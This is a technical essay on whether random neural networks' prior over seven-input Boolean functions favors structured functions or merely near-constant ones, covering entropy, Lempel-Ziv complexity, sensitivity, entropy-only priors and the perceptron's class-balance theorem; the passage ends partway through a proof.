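# Whether neural network priors favor structured functions or only near-constant ones

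## Boolean functions, random networks and measures of simplicity

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network reproduces a set of examples. Before training, the weights are random, but some functions still come up again and again, and these tend to have short descriptions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that this bias is the main reason why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. But a function that gives the same answer to almost every input also has a short description, and a preference for such functions would be much less interesting. A preference for structured functions is easier to distinguish from a preference for near-constant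 ones when every function can be written out in full.

### Truth tables

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and returns a single 0 or 1. There are 2^n possible combinations of inputs, so a table with 2^n rows describes the function completely. If the rows are in a fixed order, usually numerical (00, 01, 10, 11 for two inputs), the function can be written as its column of outputs, a string of 2^n bits. The AND of two inputs is 0001, their OR is 0111, and their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, is 0110.

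Each bit of the string can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) functions of n inputs, which gives 16 for two inputs and 256 for three. With seven inputs, the table has 128 rows and there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues use seven inputs, as does much of the later work. A computer can write out any one of these 128-bit tables almost instantly but could not go through them all.

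### Networks, the parameter-function map and the prior

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, sums the products, adds a constant b and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The usual choice for that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Most of the literature calls b the neuron's bias; "threshold term" is the safer name where the subject is a bias of another kind. The last neuron has a thresholded output: it returns 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. For a network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer between the inputs and the output neuron, the whole computation is

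f(x) = 1 if w₁ · ReLU(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where W₀ and w₁ hold the weights and b₀ and b₁ the threshold terms. Feed it n Boolean inputs and it always computes some Boolean function of them. A network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output, the shape that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled, has 2,001 weights and threshold terms.

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of these numbers the function that the network computes. It is many-to-one. The settings form a continuum but there are only finitely many functions, so a function typically corresponds to a whole region of settings. In a single neuron, for example, doubling every weight and the threshold term doubles the sum without changing its sign, so the function stays the same.

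The prior P(f) is the probability that the network computes f when its weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as independent Gaussians. One can estimate it by drawing the weights many times, writing out the truth table each time, and finding the fraction of draws that give f.

The prior can be calculated exactly for very small networks. One example is a single neuron with two inputs, no hidden layer and no threshold term, whose two weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. On the input 00 the sum is zero, so the output is always 0. If both weights are positive (probability 1/4), the neuron computes OR. If both are negative (probability 1/4), it computes the constant 0. If w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, the neuron computes "the value of the first input" when w₁ is larger in magnitude and "the first input and not the second" when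 w₂ is, with probability 1/8 each. Reversing the signs gives the two corresponding functions for the second input, also with probability 1/8 each. So six of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs share all the probability, unevenly, and the other ten, including XOR, have a prior of zero because no choice of weights yields them. A prior always depends both on the distribution of the weights and on the architecture's expressible functions, which are those it can compute with some setting of its weights.

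The prior might matter for generalization because many functions fit any training set. If training picks among them roughly in proportion to P(f), the prior determines how the network answers on other inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind, which they say still needs much work. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that, on Boolean functions, a Bayesian calculation from the prior captures the dominant behavior of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

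### Class balance and entropy

The crudest fact about a truth table is how many 1s it contains. This number, t, is the function's class balance. A function is constant if t is 0 or 2^n, and balanced if t is exactly half of 2^n. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, turn t into a score between 0 and 1, the entropy of the function:

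H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = t / 2^n.

Constant functions have entropy 0 and balanced ones have entropy 1. The AND of two inputs (p = 1/4) and the OR of two inputs (p = 3/4) both have an entropy of about 0.81. Entropy depends only on t, so rearranging the outputs in a truth table does not change it. Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy a "fundamental, though weak, measure of complexity".

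Almost all Boolean functions have high entropy. On seven inputs, about 96 percent of them have between 53 and 75 ones in their truth tables, which puts their entropy above 0.97. If every function were equally likely, one with far more zeros than ones, or the reverse, would be very rare.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

A better measure must account for the order of the bits. The ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity is a practical substitute from data compression. The procedure reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as finding the longest match with the text so far and extending it by one new symbol. The number of pieces is the raw measure.

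Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, give the example 010011101101100, which falls into

0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 101100.

The first two pieces are 0 and 1, since each is new. The next 0 has already occurred but 00 has not, so 00 is the third piece, and 11 and 101 follow in the same way. The sixth and last piece copies 10110 and adds a 0 (a copy may overlap the piece being built). An alternating string of the same length, 010101010101010, has only three pieces: a 0, a 1, and one long copy.

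Valle Pérez and colleagues run the procedure forwards and backwards, average the two counts and multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for a table of 128 bits. They assign the two constant strings a complexity of 7. The alternating table of 128 bits scores 21. Erturk and colleagues, who use a slightly different scaling, mapped the distribution of such scores over all strings of a given length, for lengths from 64 to 640 bits. Random strings cluster near a complexity equal to their length, or about 18 pieces at 128 bits, and strings become exponentially rarer as complexity falls. They also found many strings with low complexity and high entropy, including the alternating one.

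LZ complexity depends on the order of the rows, which is not a property of the function, although Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect negligible for numerical order. A low score is also much safer evidence of structure than a high score is of its absence, because a short deterministic procedure can build strings of maximum LZ complexity, as Estevez-Rams and colleagues show.

### Average sensitivity

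Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output, averaged over all 2^n inputs of n bits. It does not depend on the order of rows in the truth table. For the AND of two inputs, the counts are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 1. For the XOR of two inputs, every flip changes the output, so the average is 2. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) also calls this quantity total influence, because it is the sum over the input bits of how often each one decides the output. Smooth functions, whose output seldom changes between neighboring inputs, have low average sensitivity.

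### Four functions on seven inputs

Three balanced functions show that very different functions can have the same entropy. One returns the value of a single input and ignores the other six. Another is the majority vote, which returns 1 when at least four of the seven inputs are 1. The third is parity, which returns 1 when the number of 1s is odd. Each has 64 ones in its table and an entropy of 1.

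The single-input function has an average sensitivity of 1, because flipping that input always changes the output and flipping any of the other six never does. In the majority vote, an input is decisive only when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 cases, so the average is 7 × 20/64, or about 2.19. Parity has an average of 7, because every flip changes the output. For comparison, a balanced function chosen at random has an expected average of 7 × 64/127, or about 3.5, because a flip leads to one of the 127 other rows, 64 of which have the opposite output.

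| Function on seven inputs | t | Entropy | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a single input | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 64 | 1 | 2.19 |
| Typical random balanced function | 64 | 1 | about 3.5 |
| Parity | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| A single 1 in the table | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

O'Donnell proves that average sensitivity is at least 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 for a balanced function, and that the only balanced functions to reach this minimum are those that copy or negate a single input. Parity has the maximum average sensitivity for a function on seven inputs, which is 7. The majority vote has the highest average sensitivity of all monotone functions on seven inputs (those in which turning an input from 0 to 1 never turns the output from 1 to 0), but its value is still well below that of the random balanced function.

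Parity can be described in one short sentence, but it is as far from smooth as a function can be. Its LZ complexity lies in between. With inputs listed in numerical order, its table breaks into 13 pieces, compared with three or four for a function that copies a single input and about 18 for a random table. Two researchers can therefore agree that random networks favor simple functions but disagree about whether parity is one of them. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest rule in a fixed logical format, can lead to the same disagreement.

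There can be no such disagreement about functions with a single 1 in their table, like the AND of all seven inputs. There are 128 of these functions, one for each row, so seven bits are enough to specify one. The table has at most four LZ pieces wherever the 1 is. Average sensitivity is also small, because flipping an input can change the output only by moving into or out of one of the t rows that hold a 1. That caps the average at 2nt / 2^n for n inputs, which is 14/128 here. Mingard and colleagues prove a similar limit for Boolean complexity, the number of two-place connectives (such as AND and OR) in the shortest formula for the function. It is always less than 2n times the smaller of t and 2^n − t, which gives a limit of 14 here.

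Low entropy therefore implies low complexity on all these measures, but a high-entropy function can be simple or complex. At t = 64, the upper bound from Mingard and colleagues is 896 connectives, while the single-input function needs none. Of the roughly 2.4 × 10^37 balanced functions on seven inputs, nearly all have truth tables with no evident rule and take about 124 bits to specify. The few that follow an evident rule have the same entropy as the rest.

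A finding that random networks favor functions of low complexity is therefore ambiguous. It could come from an entropy bias, a preference for individual functions with lopsided class balance, because such functions are bound to score as simple. The networks could also have a residual bias, a preference for some functions over others with the same number of 1s. The question is whether a residual bias exists, how large it is compared with the entropy bias, and which functions it favors. For example, a random network with a residual bias might be more likely to compute the value of a single input, a majority vote or parity than a table with no pattern, even though all of these tables have 64 ones.

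## The 2018 sampling experiment and the objection to it

### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for a simplicity bias by drawing random weights 10^8 times for their network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. They estimated P(f) as the share of draws that produced f. They drew the weights from uniform distributions with variances set by Xavier initialization, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer.

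The experiment would mean little if the network could compute only simple functions. To check, the researchers picked 1,000 of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs uniformly at random and trained the network on each. The network fitted all 1,000 perfectly, so it can probably compute almost any of these functions.

Some functions came up many times in the 10^8 draws. If all possible functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat would be about 1.5 × 10^-23. The researchers ranked the functions by frequency and found that their probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. They saw the same behavior in every architecture they tried, and they later extended the ranking to 10^10 draws.

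The other main plot shows each function as a point, with LZ complexity on the horizontal axis and probability, on a logarithmic scale, on the vertical axis. The highest probability at each complexity falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises. Gaussian weights gave a similar picture at two variances, in smaller samples of 10^7 draws.

This plot covers only a small part of the space of functions. The researchers left out functions that turned up only once in 10^8 draws, because each would get an estimated probability of 10^-8 even if its true probability were much lower. The line they fitted along the upper edge of the points falls to 10^-8 at a complexity of about 70, or ten LZ pieces, while a random table has a complexity of about 126. The experiment therefore compares very simple functions with moderately simple ones, and typical functions are absent because each is far too rare to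 come up twice.

### What the simplicity bound asserts

The line along the upper edge comes from a general result. Camargo and Louis, together with Kamaludin Dingle, had studied maps that turn inputs into outputs, with examples from across science and engineering, and proposed a ceiling on how probable an output can be when the inputs are random. For the parameter-function map, the inputs are the weights and the outputs are the functions, so the bound reads

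P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is LZ complexity, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the map and the choice of measure, but not on f. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated a at about 0.38 and b at about 0. With those values, the probability is at most 0.16 for a constant function (complexity 7), 0.004 for the function that copies the first input (complexity 21), and 4 × 10^-11 for parity (complexity 91).

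The bound follows from a compression argument. Suppose each weight can take only finitely many values, as on any computer. Each function f can then be assigned a binary code about log₂(1/P(f)) bits long, so more probable functions get shorter codes. A program can print the truth table of f if it contains this code, a description of the network, and the rule for drawing the weights. The shortest program for f is therefore no longer than log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1, which means that a function that comes up often must have a short description.

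The constant is the length of the part of the program that describes the network. It hardly matters for large n, because it grows only with the logarithm of n while a typical truth table takes 2^n bits. With seven inputs, the table has only 128 bits, and describing the network could easily take more than that, in which case the strict theorem guarantees almost nothing. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are not fully rigorous for short strings and practical complexity measures. They rely on the observation that the bounds have worked well for many maps, some with outputs of only 20 to 100 bits.

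They also list conditions under which they expect a map to favor simple outputs. The map should have a short description, far more inputs than outputs, and a large number of possible outputs. It should be nonlinear, and it should not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression algorithm even though a short program generates them. They call this last condition perhaps the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that no function in the sample had both high probability and high LZ complexity.

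The bound prevents complex functions from having a high probability, but it allows simple functions to have a very low one. A map that gave all 2^128 functions the same probability would satisfy it, because no table of 128 bits needs a program much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that arguments of this kind do not prove that a map is biased.

A network that could compute only constant functions, or only linear ones, would also satisfy the upper bound. For example, the single neuron with two inputs from the previous section never computes XOR. XOR has a very short description, but the bound allows it to have zero probability because it only limits how high a probability can be. Showing that networks favor simple functions in general would require a lower bound, which would guarantee every function with a short description at least a certain probability. Dingle and his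 coauthors argue that the probability of a randomly sampled output is likely to be close to the upper bound, but this does not rule out simple functions that the network almost never computes, because they are unlikely to appear in the sample.

The bound therefore cannot settle whether networks favor structure, because it is compatible with a preference for near-constant functions alone and also with a preference for every kind of regularity.

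### Five measures that move together

One might suspect that the result depends on a quirk of LZ complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the plot with four other measures and found the same downward trend each time:

- Entropy.
- Boolean expression complexity. A standard algorithm rewrites the function as a small OR of ANDs, and the score is the number of operations in the result.
- Generalization complexity, which adds two fractions: how often the output changes when one input bit flips, and how often it changes when two bits flip. The first fraction is average sensitivity divided by the number of inputs.
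- The critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs for which at least one single-bit flip changes the output.

They regard agreement between measures as a sign of robustness, because if probability falls with every measure one can compute, it probably also falls with whatever measure would describe networks best. One participant in the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post about this line of research, similarly saw nothing special in the researchers' measure and thought that other measures might predict the probable functions as well or better.

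But the five measures correlate across the sampled functions, and part of this correlation is unavoidable. If a function on seven inputs has only t ones in its truth table, its critical sample ratio is at most 8t/128, because each 1 can affect only its own row and the seven neighboring ones. Its generalization complexity is at most 4t/128. The other three measures have similar limits, so every near-constant function scores low on all five.

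Balanced functions have no such limits, and there the measures can disagree completely. Some values are easy to work out by hand:

| Function on seven inputs | Entropy | LZ complexity | Generalization complexity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven inputs | 0.07 | 17.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Value of the first input | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical random balanced function | 1 | about 126 | about 1.01 | about 0.99 |

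The function that copies the first input has almost as low an LZ complexity as the AND of all seven inputs. Its critical sample ratio is the highest possible, because flipping the first input always changes the output. Its Boolean expression complexity is zero operations, compared with six for the AND. Parity needs 447 ANDs and ORs, because the algorithm cannot merge any two of the 64 truth-table rows where the output is 1.

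All five measures rate near-constant functions as simple, but they agree on little else. The downward trend in all five plots is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A lopsided class balance limits all five scores, so we would expect the same trend if the network favored functions with that imbalance.

### The objection at full strength

Suppose a network's prior depended only on class balance and gave a function less probability the closer its truth table came to half ones. The network would then give a balanced function with an obvious rule the same probability as a balanced function with no rule.

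Sampling it could still produce a plot much like the one from 2018. Near-constant functions would recur often, and their low entropy forces low LZ complexity, so they would appear at the upper left. Functions with more ones would be rarer and nearly always more complex, so they would appear lower and further right. Nothing would appear at the upper right. The cloud of points would slope downward, and a line along its upper edge would look like the simplicity bound.

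Balanced functions with a short description, such as the function that returns the first input, could reveal this prior. They would have low complexity and low probability, so they would belong at the lower left of the plot. But if they were rare enough, none would come up twice in 10^8 draws, and the plot would not include them. The absence of simple but improbable functions would then be a result of the sampling. The LZ plot also does not mark the class balance of each point, so it does not show on its own how many of the frequent functions are balanced.

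If the objection is right, the sampling experiment demonstrates a real bias, but not one that could explain much of what networks learn. That would weaken the larger claim that the prior explains why networks generalize. A preference for lopsided outputs would help with tasks in which one answer is much more common than the other. But it would not help a network that has seen half the truth table of the majority vote fill in the rest, because the prior would not favor one answer on some unseen inputs and a different answer on others.

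A preference for near-constant functions could produce the downward slope by itself, but the objection doesn't establish that it did. The same slope would appear if the network also favored, among balanced functions, those with short descriptions.

### One simple function or some simple function

The phrase "biased towards simple functions" can also mean two things. It can mean that a given simple function is more probable than a given complex one, or that a random draw is likely to produce some simple function. Neither implies the other, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones.

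Class balance gives an extreme example. On seven inputs, 128 functions have a single 1 in their table and about 2.4 × 10^37 are balanced. Even if a prior favored each function with a single 1 over each balanced function by a factor of 10^18, a draw would still be about 2 × 10^17 times as likely to give a balanced function as one with a single 1.

Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a different experiment. They drew random weights 1,000 times for a shallow network and for a deeper one with three convolutional layers, both built to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They estimated the critical sample ratio of each function on 1,000 of the images. The deeper network produced simple functions much more often than the shallow one, which was more likely to produce a complex function than a simple one. The researchers point out that the shallow network could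 still have a simplicity bias, because there are exponentially more complex functions than simple ones, and without a bias they would have dominated much more heavily.

The plot of probability against LZ complexity and the simplicity bound both concern individual functions. With the fitted constants, the upper bound on the probability of a table of complexity 126 is about 2^-48. Nearly all of the 2^128 functions have about that complexity, and since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, their average probability is at most about 2^-128. The typical function's probability must therefore be at least 2^80 times smaller than the bound, so adding up the bounds would not show how often a random network computes a simple function.

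For the aggregate question, the final version of the paper includes histograms that count each function in proportion to its probability. Unlike the original plot, they show the distribution of complexity that results from drawing weights at random. But they do not remove the objection, because a network that computed a constant function in half of all draws would have a strong aggregate bias towards simplicity even if it had no bias towards any other kind of structure.

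### Who raises the objection, and what the authors answer

The objection about class balance is mostly implicit in public criticism of this research. *Nature Communications* published the referees' reports on *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a later paper from the same group that also uses functions of seven inputs. One of the three referees called the setting, a ten-layer network with 40 neurons per layer, "extremely unrealistic". Another asked what the work added to existing theory about very wide networks, and the third asked for a statistical test of one of the comparisons. None asked whether class balance could account for the results. The authors defended the small system as a deliberate simplification, like the simplified models physicists use to study magnetism, and reported very similar results in the limit of infinite width.

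Other critics have questioned the use of Kolmogorov complexity, and a reply in the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* agrees that it is not the best measure for this purpose. This concern is related to the claim that a network favors only near-constant functions, because it leaves open which simple functions the network favors, but it is not the same claim.

The researchers themselves come closest to stating the objection. The title of a 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2018 paper, refers to a bias towards low entropy. In an appendix to the 2018 paper, under the heading "Lempel-Ziv versus Entropy", the researchers consider whether LZ complexity predicts generalization only because it correlates with entropy.

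Valle Pérez and colleagues answer that the prior does not favor only near-constant functions. They trained networks on target functions that all had an entropy of 1, and the error still varied with the complexity of the target. They add in a footnote that networks generalize on some functions with the maximum LZ complexity, provided those functions came from a random network rather than a uniform draw over all truth tables. They take this as a sign that networks respond to a kind of simplicity that LZ complexity does not measure.

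An early version of the paper goes further and builds a toy model of the rival explanation, a learner that picks among all functions consistent with the training data. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with its entropy and depends on nothing else. The researchers derived exact expressions for how often this learner would choose a function with a given entropy and error, and compared the results with those of a trained network.

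The toy learner did quite well. Like the network, it found functions whose entropy rose with the target's entropy. For low-entropy targets it tended to choose functions with low error, whereas a learner with no bias mostly chose functions with high entropy and high error. But the network generalized significantly better than the toy learner on some targets. The researchers concluded that an entropy bias "does not capture the full bias", and also cited clear outliers in one of their plots of probability against complexity.

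The comparison between learners is indirect evidence about the prior, because it involves training. Louis (2024) treats the bias of the parameter-function map and the role of the training algorithm as separate hypotheses, and either could in principle let a network beat the toy learner. The outliers come from random weights alone, so they are direct evidence about the prior. How much they count against the objection depends on how often a prior based only on class balance would produce similar functions.

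## What a preference for class balance alone would predict

How often a prior based on class balance alone would produce such outliers is a matter of arithmetic, once the objection becomes a definite model. In an entropy-only prior, the probability of a function depends on its class balance t and on nothing else. The simplest version makes every value of t equally likely, and then makes all functions with that t equally likely. There are 2^n + 1 possible values of t and C(2^n, t) functions for each, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t rows out of N. So

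P(f) = 1 / ((2^n + 1) × C(2^n, t)).

Mingard and colleagues prove that a single neuron with no threshold term gives very nearly equal weight to every t, so the choice of equal weights is not arbitrary. The numbers below are calculated from the formula and are not published results.

### Seven inputs and a hundred million draws

With seven inputs, t has 129 possible values, so each value accounts for about 775,000 of 10^8 draws. The functions with a given value of t share its draws equally.

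| Ones in the table (t) | Number of functions | Probability of each | Expected appearances of each in 10^8 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 × 10^-3 | 775,000 |
| 1 | 128 | 6 × 10^-5 | about 6,000 |
| 2 | 8,128 | 1 × 10^-6 | 95 |
| 3 | 341,376 | 2 × 10^-8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 10.7 million | 7 × 10^-10 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 64 | 2.4 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^-40 | 3 × 10^-32 |

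The same numbers hold with zeros and ones exchanged. About half of all draws would have between 32 and 96 ones and an entropy above 0.8, and nearly all of those would have no pattern. But about 94 percent of draws would give a function seen only once, and a plot that leaves out such functions would show only the constants, the functions with up to three ones or three zeros, and increasingly sparse points for more balanced functions. The chance that any function with between 9 and 119 ones would come up twice is about 3 percent.

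A balanced function that recurs would therefore refute this prior. Weighting the class balances differently, as real networks might, would not make such a repeat likely. Even if a prior drew only balanced functions, each would have a probability of 4 × 10^-38, and the chance of any repeat in 10^8 draws would be about 2 × 10^-22. Whatever the weights, the chance that any function with an entropy above 0.5 comes up twice in those draws is less than 1 in 2,000.

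### The published samples

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against entropy for the functions from their 10^8 draws. The downward slope doesn't show whether the prior favors structured functions or only near-constant ones. The right half of the plot, where entropy is above 0.5, is the informative part because an entropy-only prior would leave it empty. Each point there is a function that such a prior would be very unlikely to produce twice in that many draws.

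The ranking of functions by frequency offers another check. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted it with a form of Zipf's law, in which the probability of the function at rank r is

P(r) = 1 / (ln(2^128) × r).

The formula has no adjustable parameters, and they found its close fit remarkable. An entropy-only prior with equal weights gives a staircase instead. The two constant functions come first, then 256 equally probable functions with a single 1 or a single 0, then 16,256 functions that share a lower probability. At the right-hand end of each step, the staircase is within a factor of about 1.4 of the Zipf line, so the overall decline is no evidence against the entropy-only prior. But along the second step, from rank 3 to rank 258, the Zipf line falls by a factor of 86 while the staircase stays flat. Other weights would raise, lower or split the steps without tilting them.

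An accurate fit to Zipf's law therefore suggests that probability varies among functions with the same t. But it is little evidence of which functions are more probable, and the variation could lie entirely among near-constant functions. For instance, a network might be more likely to put a single 1 in some rows than in others. A single neuron with no threshold term is an extreme case, since it can compute only seven of the 128 functions with a single 1.

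The clearest published case of recurring balanced functions also comes from that neuron. Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 sets of Gaussian weights for a version with seven inputs. After they excluded functions that appeared only once or twice, some balanced functions remained. The seven most probable balanced functions were those that copy a single input.

Mingard and colleagues give an exact probability for these functions when the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. To copy the last input, the neuron must have a positive weight on it and negative weights on the others, which has probability 1/2^n. The positive weight must also be larger than the combined magnitude of the others, which has probability 1/n!. With seven inputs, the product is 1 in 645,120, or about 155 appearances in 10^8 draws. The entropy-only prior gives the same function a probability of about 3 × 10^-40.

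### What an entropy-only prior could learn

An entropy-only prior also implies what a learner would predict on unseen inputs if it started from this prior and discarded every function that disagreed with the outputs it had seen.

Swapping two rows of a truth table does not change t, so it does not change the function's probability under an entropy-only prior. Statisticians call a random sequence with this property exchangeable. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that every exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones can be generated by first choosing the number of ones at random and then choosing their order, with all orders equally likely. *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024) also uses the fact that, given its label counts, an exchangeable sequence is equally likely to be in any order. Exchangeable priors over truth tables are therefore the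 same as entropy-only priors.

Zabell also shows that the version with equal weights is identical to drawing a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, then filling in each row independently, writing a 1 with probability p. The learner can infer something about p from the outputs it has seen, but nothing else about the other rows, because the rows are independent once p is fixed.

The exact prediction takes two steps:

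1. Among any m rows, the number of ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m, because filling in m rows is the same procedure with a shorter table. A particular set of m outputs with k ones therefore has probability 1/((m + 1) × C(m, k)).
2. The probability that the next row holds a 1 is the probability of those outputs followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the outputs alone. That ratio simplifies to (k + 1)/(m + 2).

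This is Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed an infinite series of trials, but Zabell traces the version for a finite collection back to Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. The rule is the same whatever the size of the collection, whether a table has 128 rows or a million.

Suppose the learner has seen 64 of the 128 rows, and 60 of those 64 held a 0. It gives each unseen row a probability of 61/66, or about 0.92, of holding a 0. If the full table has eight ones, four of them unseen, a learner that always guesses the more likely value gets 60 of the 64 unseen rows right and misses all four ones.

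Suppose 32 of the 64 outputs were ones. The probability of a 1 on each unseen row is then 33/66, or one half. This is true whether the target is the value of a single input, the majority vote or parity, even if the 64 examples already make the rule obvious to a person.

This learner does slightly worse than chance on balanced targets. If the training set contains 34 of the 64 ones, only 30 are left for the 64 unseen rows, yet the learner now assigns ones a higher probability. With 64 training rows picked at random, always guessing the more probable answer would be right on about 46 percent of the rest. This accuracy is the same for every balanced target, however simple, whereas the error of the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues trained varied with the target's complexity.

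Putting more weight on the constants would not rescue the learner. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, examine priors that reserve extra probability for sequences whose members are all the same. In one variant, half of the probability is spread as before and the other half is split between "all zeros" and "all ones". After m identical outputs, the probability that the next one matches is

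(m + 1)/(m + 2) × (m + 4)/(m + 3).

After 64 zeros, the extra weight on constant functions raises the probability of another 0 from 0.985 to 0.9995. The probability that all 64 remaining rows hold a 0 rises much more, from 0.50 to 0.985. Once the learner has seen both a 0 and a 1, neither constant is possible, so the extra weight has no effect and Laplace's original rule applies again. A network that computed constants most of the time could therefore be very good at learning constants without being any better at learning majority votes.

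The same limit holds for any other weights on t. Zabell gives a general rule, due to Bruno de Finetti, for every finite exchangeable sequence. The formula includes the weights, but the only feature of the observed data it uses is the number of zeros and ones. If the prior is symmetric between zeros and ones, equal counts give a prediction of one half.

Exchangeability also means that the distance between two inputs does not affect how likely their outputs are to agree. With equal weights on t, any two rows agree with probability 2/3, whether the inputs differ in one bit or in all seven. By contrast, a single neuron with Gaussian weights and no threshold term gives the same output to 1111111 and 0111111 with probability about 0.88, because the two sums share six weights. For 1110000 and 0001111, the sums share no weights and the probability is one half. A learner whose prior has this kind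 of correlation can infer more from nearby examples than from distant ones.

### Two ways to hold class balance fixed

The evidence from the single neuron can be challenged, because a neuron with no hidden layer can compute only a tiny share of the balanced functions. Even if all the balanced functions it can compute were equally likely, some would recur in a large sample. Whether the neuron has a residual bias therefore depends on whether it is compared with a random choice among all balanced functions or only among those it can compute.

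One control compares a function's probability with the average probability of all functions with the same t. The other, which Mingard and colleagues use, averages only over the expressible functions with that t. Both averages divide the same total probability, but the number of functions they divide it by can differ vastly.

The two controls give very different results for the two-input neuron from the first section. It can compute one function with no ones, two with a single 1, two with two ones and one with three ones. Each of these four class balances has a total probability of 1/4, shared equally among its functions. Under the second control, there is therefore no residual bias. But the neuron can compute only two of the six balanced functions of two inputs, the ones that copy an input, and under the first control that is a large residual bias.

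It also affects what the neuron can learn. Suppose the output is 1 for the input 01 and 0 for the input 11. The output for 01 requires the second weight to be positive, and the output for 11 then requires the first weight to be negative, so the output for 10 must be 0. An entropy-only prior, with one 1 in two examples, would give each output for 10 a probability of one half. The neuron's answer is right for any target it can compute, but the second control doesn't count this in the neuron's favor because the list of expressible functions already includes the structure.

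Mingard and colleagues calculate that a five-input neuron with uniformly distributed weights copies its last input 3.08 times as often as it computes the average function among the 370 balanced ones it can express. For Gaussian weights, their simulations suggest a factor of about ten. Compared with the average over all 601,080,390 balanced functions of five inputs, the factor for uniform weights is about five million, mostly because the neuron can express only 370 of them.

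The narrower control is still useful because it isolates what the distribution of the weights adds to the limits of the architecture. The wider control can mislead if used alone, because an architecture that could compute only a few hundred patternless tables would also depart enormously from an entropy-only prior, without favoring structure. Anyone who finds a departure therefore also has to check which functions gain from it.

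Mingard and colleagues met this difficulty when they compared a single neuron with an entropy-only prior nearly identical to the one above. A neuron with seven inputs has a probability of exactly 1/64 of outputting 0 on all 64 rows in which a given input is 0. For the prior with equal weights on all 129 class balances, the probability is 1/65, since the number of ones in any 64 rows is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 64. Despite the close match, Mingard and colleagues caution that the neuron's limited expressivity makes it unclear how much of its behavior is due to entropy bias and how much to a bias among functions with the same t. Two priors can give almost the same total probability to a large set of functions even if their probabilities for individual functions differ by a factor of millions.

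The two controls coincide when a network can compute every function. Mingard and colleagues prove that a network with seven inputs and threshold terms can do this with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. If such a network produces the same balanced function repeatedly, a lack of alternatives can't be the explanation, because the network can compute all 2.4 × 10^37 balanced functions.

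## The single-layer perceptron: an exact entropy bias and what remains at fixed class balance

A perceptron is a single neuron with a thresholded output and no hidden layer. It can compute very few functions, but Mingard and colleagues proved an exact formula for its entropy bias when it has no threshold term. We can therefore remove the effect of class balance from the prior and examine what remains.

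### Why every class balance is equally likely

The theorem concerns a perceptron with n inputs coded as 0 and 1 and no threshold term. Its weights come from a distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight is reversed, such as independent Gaussians with mean zero or a uniform distribution centered on zero. Then

P(t) = 2^-n for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

The remaining value, t = 2^n, is impossible because the all-zero input gives a sum of 0 and hence an output of 0.

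To prove this, we can draw the weights in two stages, first their magnitudes and then their signs. Because the distribution is symmetric, all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely whatever the magnitudes are. There are also 2^n possible values of t, so it is enough to show that no two sign patterns give the same t when the magnitudes are fixed.

1. Let S be the set of inputs with positive weights, and let X be the set of inputs that equal 1 in a given row of the truth table. For any set of inputs, call the sum of its weights' magnitudes its total.
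2. In row X, the neuron's sum is the total of the inputs in both X and S, minus the total of those in X but not in S.
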